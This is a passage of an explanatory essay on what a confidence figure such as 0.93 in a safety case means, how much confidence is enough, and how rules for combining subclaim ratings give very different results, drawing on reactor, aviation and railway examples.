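where *p* is the probability that the software has no faults and *q* is its failure probability per demand if it does have some. With *p* at 0.93 and *q* at 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 0.0007 for one demand, about 4.4 percent for 100 and almost exactly 7 percent for 1,000. It never goes above 7 percent, however long the software runs. For this kind of claim, then, 0.07 really is a ceiling on the chance of failure over a lifetime, and a good estimate for a long one.

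This can be a considerable advantage. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90 percent sure that it will never cause an accident, one could show either that its failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand or, with 90 percent confidence, that it has no dangerous faults. Rushby and colleagues think the second kind of reasoning explains how airliner software certification works. Certifiers mostly examine requirements, code and the links between them. These checks can't measure a failure rate, but they can support the belief that there are no faults.

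Even so, a ceiling on the chance of failure over a system's lifetime may not be enough. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software that has a 90 percent chance of being free of catastrophic faults, but would fail on 1 flight in 100 if it had any. It might formally satisfy a rule that no catastrophic failure is expected in the life of the fleet. Yet the chance of a catastrophe on the first flight would be 1 in 1,000, which they expect people would find unacceptable. They would want some evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had such faults.

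A claim such as "all hazards were identified" is less directly linked to accidents, so the doubt about it is neither an estimate of the chance of an accident nor an upper limit on it. If the claim is false, the team missed at least one hazard, but the circumstances that make that hazard dangerous may never arise, or a safeguard meant for another hazard may deal with it. An accident can also happen when the claim is true, because identifying a hazard doesn't remove it. Suppose the chance of an accident over the life of a plant is 1 in 1,000 if the team found every hazard and 1 in 50 if it missed some. With 0.93 confidence in the claim, the total chance is 0.93 × 0.001 + 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.00233, about a thirtieth of the 0.07 doubt. At a more dangerous plant, the total could be above 0.07.

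### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby use a very similar formula to work out the overall risk when a safety argument might be mistaken. They call this "chain of confidence" reasoning and take it from a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their notation,

*R* = *P*ok × *R*ok + (1 − *P*ok) × *R*¬ok.

*P*ok is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*ok is the risk according to the argument, and *R*¬ok is the risk one would estimate without the argument.

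This formula has the same form as the reactor formula, but confusing the two could be misleading, because *R*¬ok has to allow for a flawed argument having a true conclusion, while *b* does not. If the assessors found a mistake in the reactor argument, they would lose their reason to believe that the system meets its target, but the system might still meet it.

Suppose the reactor argument is correct with probability 0.93, and half of the systems with flawed arguments meet the target anyway. If systems that meet the target fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and those that miss it fail on 1 in 100, *R*¬ok is 0.00505 and the overall risk is about 0.00045 per demand. Confidence in the claim itself is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.965. Putting 0.965 into the reactor formula, with *b* at 0.01, gives the same 0.00045. Using 0.93 instead gives 0.000793, because it treats every system with a flawed argument as missing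 the target.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) had applied the same reasoning to scientific estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

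If a report estimates a risk at one in a billion and its argument is flawed, the risk is probably higher than the estimate, because almost all other possible values are higher. The same is true of a strong safety claim. Ord and colleagues accept that for risks in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. The correction hardly matters for a moderately high risk, and in their example an estimate moves from 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

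Ord and colleagues also tried to estimate how often arguments fail. They cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The comparison with safety cases can only be rough, but it gives some reason to be suspicious of an assessor who puts the chance of a flawed argument at one in a million.

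### Reading 0.93 as a success rate

Someone could also make the same mistake by thinking that the protection system works 93 percent of the time. That would mean about 7 failures in every 100 demands, and a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 of no failures in 100 demands. With *a* at 0.0001 and *b* at 0.01, the actual chance of no failures in 100 demands is about 95 percent.

A decision maker who read 0.93 confidence as a 0.07 chance of failure would probably reject a system that may well be good enough. They might also ask engineers to change the system, which is necessary to raise a success rate, when raising confidence may only require running more tests or checking the test oracle. Engineers could also raise the confidence figure by weakening the claim, but that would not make the reactor safer.

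### How far the weather forecast helps

The forecast analogy used by Barrett and colleagues, with its 95 percent confidence in a sunny day, can encourage the misreading. "It will be sunny all day tomorrow" is a claim about an event, like "there will be no failure in the next ten years". In this case, the doubt of 0.05 is the chance that the day will not be fully sunny. A reader who applies the same reasoning to the reactor will wrongly conclude that the system has a 0.07 chance of failing.

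A closer parallel is a forecaster who says that the chance of rain is at most 10 percent and is 95 percent confident of that. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that the forecaster is wrong, not the chance of rain. If the chance of rain is 10 percent when the forecaster is right and 60 percent when they are wrong, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 12.5 percent. As with the reactor, nobody can work this out without knowing how far off the forecaster tends to be when wrong.

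Barrett and colleagues write the probability that a deployed system will be safe as a function of two quantities, the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for that claim, but they don't specify the function. The reactor formula suggests that the function also needs *b*, or at least an assumption about it.

Assessors also lack a forecaster's track record, which affects how far anyone should trust their 0.93. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people tend to judge probabilities well only where they make predictions and then find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do every day. An expert in safety-critical software has worked on comparatively few products, and hardly any of them fail on nearly every demand. For the reliable ones, the expert rarely has enough information to know the true failure probability.

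## How much confidence is enough?

Diemert and Weber ask why 0.93 should be enough confidence rather than 0.92 or 0.94. The answer depends on what the claim states and on what people stand to gain or lose by relying on it, so nobody can answer the question from the figure alone.

### One belief, several figures

Suppose the reactor's assessors describe everything they believe about the protection system's failure probability, instead of judging a single claim. Their central estimate is about 1 in 107,000 per demand, and they think there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true value is within a factor of five of it. A log-normal distribution can represent this belief, with the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability following a bell curve with a mean of −5.03 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

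The assessors' confidence in a limit is the share of the curve that lies below it. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, so their confidence in it is 0.93. The same curve gives 0.52 for "at most 1 in 100,000" and 0.998 for "at most 1 in 1,000". A company with a general pass mark of 0.95 would accept only the "1 in 1,000" claim, although all three claims are about the same system and rest on the same evidence.

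By comparison, a difference of 0.01 in confidence has little effect. These assessors could claim a limit on the failure probability of about 1 in 11,100 with a confidence of 0.92, or about 1 in 8,700 with 0.94. Each step of 0.01 changes the limit by roughly 12 percent, and they don't know the failure probability nearly that precisely.

Many assessors raise their confidence by claiming less. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a rule of thumb in which safety assessors allow for their uncertainty by treating a system as one grade worse than the evidence suggests. The grades are the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For a system that acts on demand, SIL 1 means an average failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each higher level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter.

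Their calculations support the habit. In one example, the most likely failure probability is 0.003, well inside SIL 2, but the assessors are so unsure that their confidence in SIL 2 or better is only about 67 percent. A long tail of high failure probabilities pulls the average up to 0.01, the boundary with SIL 1. Confidence in SIL 1 or better is 99.9 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a published case study. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it met SIL 2, yet their answers implied an average failure probability of about 0.01 again.

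Claiming less helps only if the weaker claim is still enough for the plant. Engineers normally derive the limit from the accident they want to prevent. A worked example in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* starts with a fire once in ten years and a rule that the worst outcome may occur at most once in 100,000 years. Two automatic safety functions satisfy the rule if each fails on at most 1 demand in 100. At Sizewell B, a review of the whole plant showed that the weaker limit was enough. Without such a review, a team that relaxes its claim from 1 failure in 10,000 demands to 1 in 1,000 may end up more confident in a claim that is too weak to be useful.

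Some top claims describe a system only as "acceptably safe" and give no limit. Given the belief above, a reader who takes this to mean 1 in 100,000 should have a confidence of 0.52, and one who takes it to mean 1 in 1,000 should have 0.998. If the assessors report 0.93, neither reader can tell which limit the assessors meant or what discovery would show the claim to be false.

The remedy is to state the limit in the claim, for example that the protection system fails to shut down an overheating reactor on at most 1 demand in 10,000 under the operating conditions listed in the safety case. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise putting a required reliability in the top claim and building the argument to support it.

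### A threshold from the stakes

Once the claim has a fixed limit, a decision maker can work out how much confidence the decision needs. Let *B* be the net benefit of using the system if the claim is true, *L* the net loss if it is false, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Not using the system counts as zero. On average, use then brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

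If the loss equals the benefit, any confidence above 0.5 is enough. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. Confidence of 0.92 breaks even when the loss is 11.5 times the benefit, 0.93 when it is 13.3 times, and 0.94 when it is 15.7 times. The answer to Diemert and Weber's question is therefore that 0.93 is enough and 0.92 is too little only when the loss is between 11.5 and 13.3 times the benefit.

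*L* has to be an average over all the ways in which the claim could be false, not just the cost of an accident, because a system that misses its limit may still never fail. Suppose that a failed shutdown would cost 10,000 times what the plant earns between one demand and the next. Using the system is then profitable on average if its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Under the log-normal belief, a system that misses this limit fails on average about once in 3,700 demands. Its expected accident cost per demand is 2.7 times the earnings, so *L*, the cost minus the earnings, is 1.7. If the claim is true, the expected cost is only 0.16, and *B* is 0.84. The threshold is 1.7/(1.7 + 0.84), or about 0.67, well below the confidence of 0.93.

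Now suppose the doubt is mostly about the test oracle, and a system that misses the limit would typically fail on 1 demand in 100. *L* rises to 99 and the threshold to about 0.99, so the same confidence of 0.93 is much too low.

The threshold also depends on which claim the assessors choose. The table goes back to the log-normal belief and keeps the same costs.

| Claim: the system fails on at most | Confidence | Break-even threshold |
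|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100,000 | 0.52 | None; use pays even if the claim is false |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

If the system misses the target of 1 failure in 100,000 demands, the assessors' belief implies that it would fail on about 1 demand in 15,000, which is still good enough. The 0.52 supports the same decision as the 0.998, though it looks low, because every row describes the same belief. A single pass mark for all claims would treat the rows differently.

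### Where the break-even rule falls short

Using the rule requires putting a value on the loss, and any value is contentious when an accident could kill people. The people who would suffer are often not the ones who benefit. If a decision maker can say only that the loss is between 5 and 50 times the benefit, the threshold is between 0.83 and 0.98. That range is enough to reject a confidence of 0.6 or accept one of 0.995, but not to decide on 0.93.

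If the plant already runs with an older protection system, *B* and *L* should measure the change from that system rather than from zero, because refusing a replacement that is probably better also carries risk.

A more practical weakness is that the rule offers only two choices, to use the system or refuse it, when the decision maker can usually ask for more evidence. Suppose the loss is 10 times the benefit, so the threshold is 0.91. With a confidence of 0.93, using the system brings an average gain of 0.23*B*. If a further study could show with certainty whether the claim is true, the company could use the system only if it is, for an average gain of 0.93*B*. The study would be worth up to 0.70*B*, even though the confidence is already above the threshold. Real studies are less conclusive and cause delay, so they are worth less, but they may still be worth buying.

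The extra testing needed to raise confidence is easy to calculate. With the uniform prior used earlier, going from 0.92 to 0.93 takes about 1,335 more failure-free demands, and going from 0.93 to 0.94 takes about 1,540. If a simulator can run one demand a minute, the second step takes about 26 hours, so a team that stopped at 0.93 ought to have a reason for not continuing.

Bloomfield and Rushby think of a threshold as a balance between confidence and the cost of gaining it, which people often strike informally or never state. Much British safety regulation rests on ALARP, the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. In 1998, a study group on computers in the British nuclear industry proposed adding ACARP, the principle that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a claim is true. Under ACARP, a confidence of 0.93 is enough if reaching 0.94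 would take unreasonable effort. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom took part in the study, regulators had not adopted the recommendation by 2007.

Some regulators may reject expected value for the worst accidents, because it allows a large enough benefit to justify almost any chance of disaster. Aviation's rule against catastrophic failures in the life of a fleet does not weigh benefits against risk in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby consider reading the rule as requiring 0.9 confidence that an aircraft type has no critical fault, but they note that regulators who approve ten types on that basis should expect one of them to have such a fault.

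Bloomfield and Rushby solve this by limiting what the first decision has to cover. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its life. But at first the regulator only needs to be confident about perhaps six months of operation by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft will be flying. A confidence of 0.9, together with the flight tests, might then be enough to begin service, though not to predict how the whole fleet will perform over decades.

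### What engineering standards require

Standards mostly set how much work and checking a system needs, based on how dangerous its failure would be. They seldom state how confident anyone must be in the result.

DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, has five assurance levels, from A for the most critical software down to E. Level A software must meet 71 objectives. Bloomfield and Rushby report that DO-178C and the regulations around it link Level A to a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of flight, and Level D to 1 in 1,000. DO-178C sets no confidence figure to go with these probabilities, and American regulators describe the one in a billion as only "an aid to engineering judgment". If faulty software were certain to fail, meeting the Level A figure would take a confidence of 0.999999999 that the software had no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

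Lundteigen explains that a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 leads to three kinds of requirement. The calculated failure probability must lie within the level's range, the hardware must tolerate a minimum number of faults, and developers must follow suitable working methods. Lundteigen compares the fault-tolerance rule to "brake pads" on trust in the calculation, because an engineer who starts from optimistic failure rates can produce a design that is too simple. The rule allows for doubt about the calculation without requiring anyone to quantify it.

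Bloomfield and colleagues found that the first edition of IEC 61508 did not explicitly address how confident anyone had to be that a system met its SIL. It did give confidence figures for particular kinds of evidence, including 70 percent for data on hardware failure rates and examples at 95, 99 and 99.9 percent. Requiring only 70 percent for the system as a whole would leave almost no margin, because in their SIL 2 example the average failure probability reaches the SIL 1 boundary when confidence falls to about 67 percent. Under their worst-case assumption that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, SIL 2 would need at least 99 percent confidence.

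The second edition, from 2010, comes closer to setting a threshold for some hardware. Analog Devices' *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions* identifies one clause that requires failure data at 70 percent confidence and another that requires 90 percent. The stricter clause applies to Route 2H, an option for equipment with an extensive record in the field. According to the trade magazine PTQ (2024), engineers who choose this route must improve the system until they are more than 90 percent confident that it achieves its target. This is a confidence requirement for a claim about failure probability, but it concerns hardware reliability data and doesn't cover design mistakes in software.

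The choice between 70 and 90 percent confidence matters most when there have been few failures. If a component has had no failures in a million hours of testing, moving from 70 to 90 percent raises the failure rate that engineers must assume from 1,204 to 2,303 per billion hours. After ten failures, the same change raises the rate by a factor of only 1.2, according to Analog Devices.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that, for software, IEC 61508 does not require anyone to demonstrate the reliability that a SIL implies. An annex to the standard offers guidance on using past operation as evidence. The paper gives the amount needed at two common confidence levels, without endorsing either in general. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, 99 percent confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, as in the reactor example, and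 95 percent takes 30,000.

Ladkin and Littlewood are more worried about developers who put their operating hours into the formula and accept the result without question. In a typical case, a client has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than twice what SIL 3 would need at 99 percent confidence. But the calculation holds only if the inputs in the new application follow exactly the same distribution as those in the log, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that in practice. The IEC, which publishes the standard, is revising the annex and has prepared a third edition with new wording and examples for it.

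Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells inspectors in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that they should normally take failure probabilities to be conservative estimates, "meaning a confidence level of 95 - 99%". Risk analysis for a whole plant is an exception because it typically uses best estimates. If an inspector accepted the reactor's 0.93 as the same kind of confidence, it would fall just short of that range. With the log-normal belief, the assessors could instead claim a limit of about 1 in 7,600 at 95 percent confidence or 1 in 2,500 at 99 percent. Fixing the confidence and adjusting the limit makes claims about different systems easier to compare, provided the assessors use the same method.

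Even so, passing 95 percent would not be enough for approval. The reactor's target of 1 in 10,000 is also the strongest claim ONR thinks anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. For software, ONR relies mainly on evidence of high-quality development and a thorough examination by an independent team, with statistical tests in support. The operator must also justify its confidence and explain why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. This requirement is close to ACARP, although the guide doesn't use that name. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable standard.

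### Setting the threshold before the result

A decision maker should choose the threshold before the assessors report their confidence. Otherwise, if they report 0.93, people who want the plant to open can argue for a threshold of 0.9, and people who oppose it can argue equally well for 0.95, because *L* and *B* are uncertain enough to support either.

Fixing the threshold alone doesn't stop assessors from adjusting other parts of the assessment to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and their confidence is 0.93. With the log-normal belief, they could reach 0.95 by changing the limit in the claim from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,600, without learning anything new about the system. If the 0.93 is instead the product of five ratings of 0.986, they could reach 0.95 by raising each rating to 0.990, and a reviewer would struggle to object to any of the five changes. The decision maker therefore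 needs to settle the claim and the method along with the threshold, and to write down the estimates of gain and loss behind the threshold. It also helps to agree in advance what will happen if the confidence falls just short, such as a set number of further tests.

There can be good reasons to change the threshold later. If engineers discover that a failed shutdown would send toxic gas towards a nearby town, the loss is greater than anyone had assumed, and the threshold should rise whether or not the system has already passed.

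## Can two confidence figures be compared?

Suppose two companies submit safety cases for similar protection systems, one with a confidence of 0.93 and the other with 0.85. Even if both figures are subjective probabilities for the same claim, the higher one may belong to the weaker case. Each company combined its assessors' ratings of many subclaims into one figure, and the rule for combining them can affect that figure more than the ratings do.

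Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that rests on three subclaims, in which the assessors have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Depending on the rule used to combine these figures, confidence in the claim ranges from 0.55 to 0.997. The doubt therefore ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence | Relation it assumes between the subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
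| Add the doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All must be true; no assumption about how they are linked |
| Multiply the confidences | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must be true, and each builds on the ones before it |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | Each covers a separate and equally important part of the claim |
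| Take the highest | 0.9 | 0.9 | The strongest one already covers everything the others cover |
| Multiply the doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent |

### When every subclaim has to be true

In the argument about testing the reactor protection system, the test results establish the claim only if all three subclaims, about the procedure, the software version and the test oracle, are true. Adding the doubts, multiplying the confidences and using a conditional chain all estimate the probability that all three are true.

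The three methods differ in how they treat the overlap between doubts. Adding the doubts assumes the worst case, in which no two subclaims are false together. Multiplying the confidences assumes that learning that one subclaim is true would not change the assessors' confidence in the others. In a chain, the assessors judge each subclaim assuming that the earlier ones are true, which in the example raises 0.85 to 0.89 and 0.8 to 0.95. A chain suits steps that follow one another, as in Barrett and colleagues' argument about AI misuse.

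The probability that all three subclaims are true can't be higher than 0.8, the confidence in the weakest, however closely the subclaims are linked. Any higher result must come from a different relation between them.

### When each subclaim adds support

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply doubts when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. In their example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which a fault might cause to run. Testing gives 0.95 confidence, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 0.9. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 0.05 and 0.1 multiply to 0.005, and confidence rises to 0.995.

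Independence is a side condition that could be false. With 0.9 confidence in it, the result falls to 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.896. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diverse evidence adds little when the side condition is weak. But 0.896 is lower than the 0.95 from testing alone, so a sensible assessor would keep the 0.95. Taking the highest value also gives 0.95, because it assumes that the second method catches nothing the first one missed.

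Averaging is right when the subclaims cover separate situations. Suppose a reactor can overheat from three equally likely causes, and the assessors' confidence that the system will deal with the next overheating is 0.9, 0.85 or 0.8, depending on the cause. Their overall confidence about the next overheating is then 0.85. If the causes are not equally likely, the average should be weighted by their probabilities. But 0.85 can't be the confidence that the system deals with all three causes, because that can't exceed 0.8, the lowest of the three figures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging for arguments divided by hazard, but the top claim of such an argument is often that every hazard is under control. A reader should check whether the average is meant to support that claim or one about the next event.

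A confidence of 0.93 could come from three subclaims at 0.976 that all have to be true, or from three at only 0.59 that each support the whole claim independently. A decision maker who sees only the final figure can't tell these cases apart.

Newer methods based on subjective logic also use a rule chosen for each step. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use one operation for subclaims that must all be true, another for alternatives, and others for several sources of evidence about the same claim. Suppose two test reports each contain eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones, which gives each report a belief of 0.8 under the method's usual settings. If the reports are independent, the method counts sixteen results and belief rises to 0.89. If both reports describe the same eight tests,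 belief stays at 0.8.

### Why multiplication penalises longer arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby relied on adding doubts and multiplying confidences in their earlier report, and worked out the effect in a large argument. If a claim has three subclaims and a side condition, all at 0.99, multiplying gives the claim a confidence of 0.96. If each of those four inputs in turn rests on four more at 0.99, and so on, the top claim falls to 0.85 with two levels, 0.52 with three and 0.07 with four. Adding the doubts instead brings it to zero by the fourth level.

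The four-level argument has 256 items at the bottom. If each has a confidence of 0.99 and they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^256, or about 0.076, however the author arranges them. This figure is far too low as a probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if one item deep in its safety case is wrong.

Multiplying the confidence in each step can also make a more careful argument look worse. For the less critical Level D software, the aviation standard DO-178C allows developers to check code directly against high-level requirements. At Levels A to C, they must also write low-level requirements, check the code against them, and check them against the high-level requirements. Suppose the assessors give the single large step 0.95 and each of the two smaller steps 0.97. The more careful argument then scores 0.941, lower than the 0.95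 for the single step. Each smaller step would need more than about 0.975 for the longer argument to score higher.

Smaller steps are usually easier to check, so they may well deserve such ratings. Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors multiply the result by a factor that credits a better justification. This can restore a plausible figure, but the factor is another judgement on which two teams could differ.

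By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, because the rules always give very low confidence in the top claim and hardly reflect the argument's shape. They still multiply where the subclaims form a chain, and suggest the old rules as a supplementary check for weak subclaims. In their earlier report, they had expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two rules, which are 0.55 and 0.612 in the three-subclaim example. The other four results in the table are all above that range.

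### NASA's review of twelve methods

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway had already found problems in many other methods. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) reviewed 12 methods from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages.

For each method, they recorded what its proposers claimed and what evidence they gave. They then tried to reproduce the proposers' worked example and changed it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. Where possible, they kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. For two of the others, the papers gave no reproducible example, and for the last, the example was unsuitable for the exercise.

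Most proposers had offered only an example with a plausible result. One team had surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement doesn't show that it would. Another team had asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments. The students' judgements typically differed from the method's results by about one category on the rating scale, and from their own earlier answers by nearly as much. The team had also used the students' answers to set up the method, and Graydon and Holloway found no sign that the team had tested it on separate data.

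They concluded that without strong, direct evidence of trustworthy results, there was "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not claim that the underlying probability theories were wrong. A method might still work well on average, but its proposers would have to show this with experiments or historical studies.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

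One counterexample concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2012. It represents an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessors are 90 percent confident that those hazards are gone and 85 percent confident that the list of hazards is complete. The network gives 89.460 percent confidence that the system is safe.

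Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the hazard list to 99.9 percent, and the result rose to 89.996 percent. They then cut it to 0.1 percent (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote this as 0.01 percent), and the result fell only to 86.404 percent. Someone with almost no confidence in the hazard list would still be 86 percent confident in the system's safety. This is because, in a table of probabilities inside the network, an incomplete list can lower confidence in the premises by at most a fifth, and then only under certain conditions. Zhao and colleagues had themselves described the table as "very arbitrary".

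Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using their method would never reach the calculation in the pessimistic case, because they must first find the argument logically sound and could not accept a hazard list in which they had almost no confidence. For the other two cases, the method multiplies 90 percent by the confidence in the list, which gives 76.5 percent when that confidence is 85 percent and 89.9 percent when it is 99.9 percent.

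This answers the counterexample, because an unreliable hazard list now has a large effect. But multiplying creates a problem for low figures such as 0.1 percent. The result would be 0.09 percent, which makes sense as the probability that all the premises are true but not as the probability that the system is safe.

The logical check also helps less when reviewers accept a subclaim but aren't very sure about it. Graydon and Holloway found that, in six of the methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Suppose an argument has 20 equally weighted subclaims, 19 at 0.95 and one at 0.6. Their average is 0.93, the same as the reactor's figure, while their product is about 0.23. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the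 0.6 and investigate it, which requires looking at the individual ratings as well as the overall figure.

### Splitting one subclaim into ten

The other counterexample involves two subclaims, one with 95 percent confidence and one with 50. Their average is 72.5 percent. If the author replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. The system hasn't changed. The increase comes only from the weak subclaim now being one of 11 instead of one of two.

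Bloomfield and Rushby use this example to summarise several by Graydon and Holloway, who mostly split and merged hazards. One method scores claims from −2 to 2. A system with one poorly supported hazard scored 1.85, or "strongly satisfied", but only 1.25, or "satisfied", when the analysts treated nine of its other hazards as one. With a different method, merging 19 hazards lowered the support for safety from 0.765 to a reported 0.079. The 0.079 appears to be a slip, because it comes from dividing by the original 21 hazards when only three remain. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the grouping of hazards has changed.

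Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that a good argument divides naturally into subclaims, and that where the author can choose how to divide it, the ratings will adjust. If someone divides a test campaign into ten smaller ones, for instance, each will provide less confidence than the whole.

Dividing evidence can lower the ratings, but Graydon and Holloway were dividing claims. If assessors are 95 percent sure that ten hazards are all under control, they must be at least 95 percent sure of each one, so the ratings can't fall. Requiring the argument to be logically sound first helps only with the 50 percent subclaim, which reviewers would probably reject. If that subclaim were rated 80 percent instead, splitting the 95 percent subclaim into ten would still raise the average from 87.5 to 93.6 percent.

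Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted average is a better defence. If the ten new subclaims equally share the weight of the one they replaced, each gets 0.05 and the result stays at 72.5 percent. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that the proposers made the weights equal whenever they supplied them for an argument over hazards.

The same split has the opposite effect under multiplication, lowering the combined figure. The product of 0.95 and 0.5 is 0.475, but if the stronger subclaim is split into ten, each rated 0.95, the product falls to 0.30. The assessors would have to rate each of the ten at about 0.995 to keep the product at 0.475. An author who wanted a higher figure could therefore merge strong subclaims under multiplication and split them under the other rule.

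### Comparing versions of one argument

Graydon and Holloway suggested research that would show whether figures from different teams are comparable. Assessors who apply a method to the same argument should get similar figures, and different but acceptable arguments for the same system should produce similar figures too. Over many systems, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents, but this is hard to check because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their new method with analysis and examples, not with tests of this kind.

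Many authors accept a narrower use, in which one team uses the same method to compare versions of the same argument. In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby considered none of the rules "correct" but wanted assessors to choose one and apply it consistently. Even if a rule makes every figure too low, comparing two versions may still be useful, for example when a developer is deciding whether a cheaper set of checks would greatly reduce confidence. Barrett and colleagues took the same view when they tried the method on an AI safety case.

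The comparison is safest when the structure stays the same and only the ratings change. None of the rules in the table gives a lower result when one subclaim's rating rises and the others stay the same. The comparison is riskier when the structure changes. If the team adds a fourth subclaim at 0.95 to the original three, for example, the product falls from 0.612 to 0.581, but the average rises from 0.85 to 0.875. Whether the new version looks better depends on the rule, so the team needs to settle how the subclaims are related before it compares the figures.

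### Finding the weak points

A team can also run a sensitivity analysis, varying one rating at a time to see how much confidence in the top claim changes. Bloomfield and Rushby try this on a Bayesian network for software testing, with probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". In their model, an incorrect system has a 33 percent chance of passing its tests, largely because the test oracle is poor. If the developers first make sure the specification is easy to test against, that chance falls to 13 percent. Confidence in a system that has passed rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 percent, so someone who looks at just that figure might miss the improvement.

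A paper on railway safety gives assessors a way to find weaknesses that run through several branches of an argument. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, rate both how sure they are of each piece of evidence and how strongly it would support the claim. In one example, they are 90 percent sure that test results are correct, but the tests cover so little that their strength is only 17 percent. They are 50 percent sure of a mathematical proof that would establish the claim completely. Multiplying each rating by its strength and then combining the doubts gives

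1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.58,

if nothing else supports the claim. Complete certainty about the test results would raise this only to 0.585. Raising confidence in the proof to 0.9 would bring it to 0.92, so the team should have an expert check the proof.

An ordinary analysis of this kind changes one item at a time. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after someone finished a safety case and a piece of test equipment was then found to have been out of calibration. The fault cast doubt on every test that used the equipment, but the argument was a tree with no links between those tests. The team therefore recorded who produced and approved each piece of evidence, when they approved it, and what equipment was involved.

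One test of this approach used an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 argument strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. The program detected that a reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page verification report less than three hours after receiving it. It then lowered confidence in everything else she had approved, which included nearly all of the verification reports. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68 percent. Someone reading any single report would not have seen how much the case depended on one person. Because so many of the reports share a reviewer, assessors also should not treat them as independent when combining them.

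Hobbs and colleagues work with ratios because they regard the original ratings only as starting points. But even the relative size of a fall in confidence depends on the rule used to combine the ratings. If assessors halved all three ratings in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the product would fall by 87.5 percent and the average by 50 percent, but the result of multiplying doubts would fall by only about 19 percent. The 67.68 percent fall therefore doesn't show that this safety case is more fragile than one assessed by another method.

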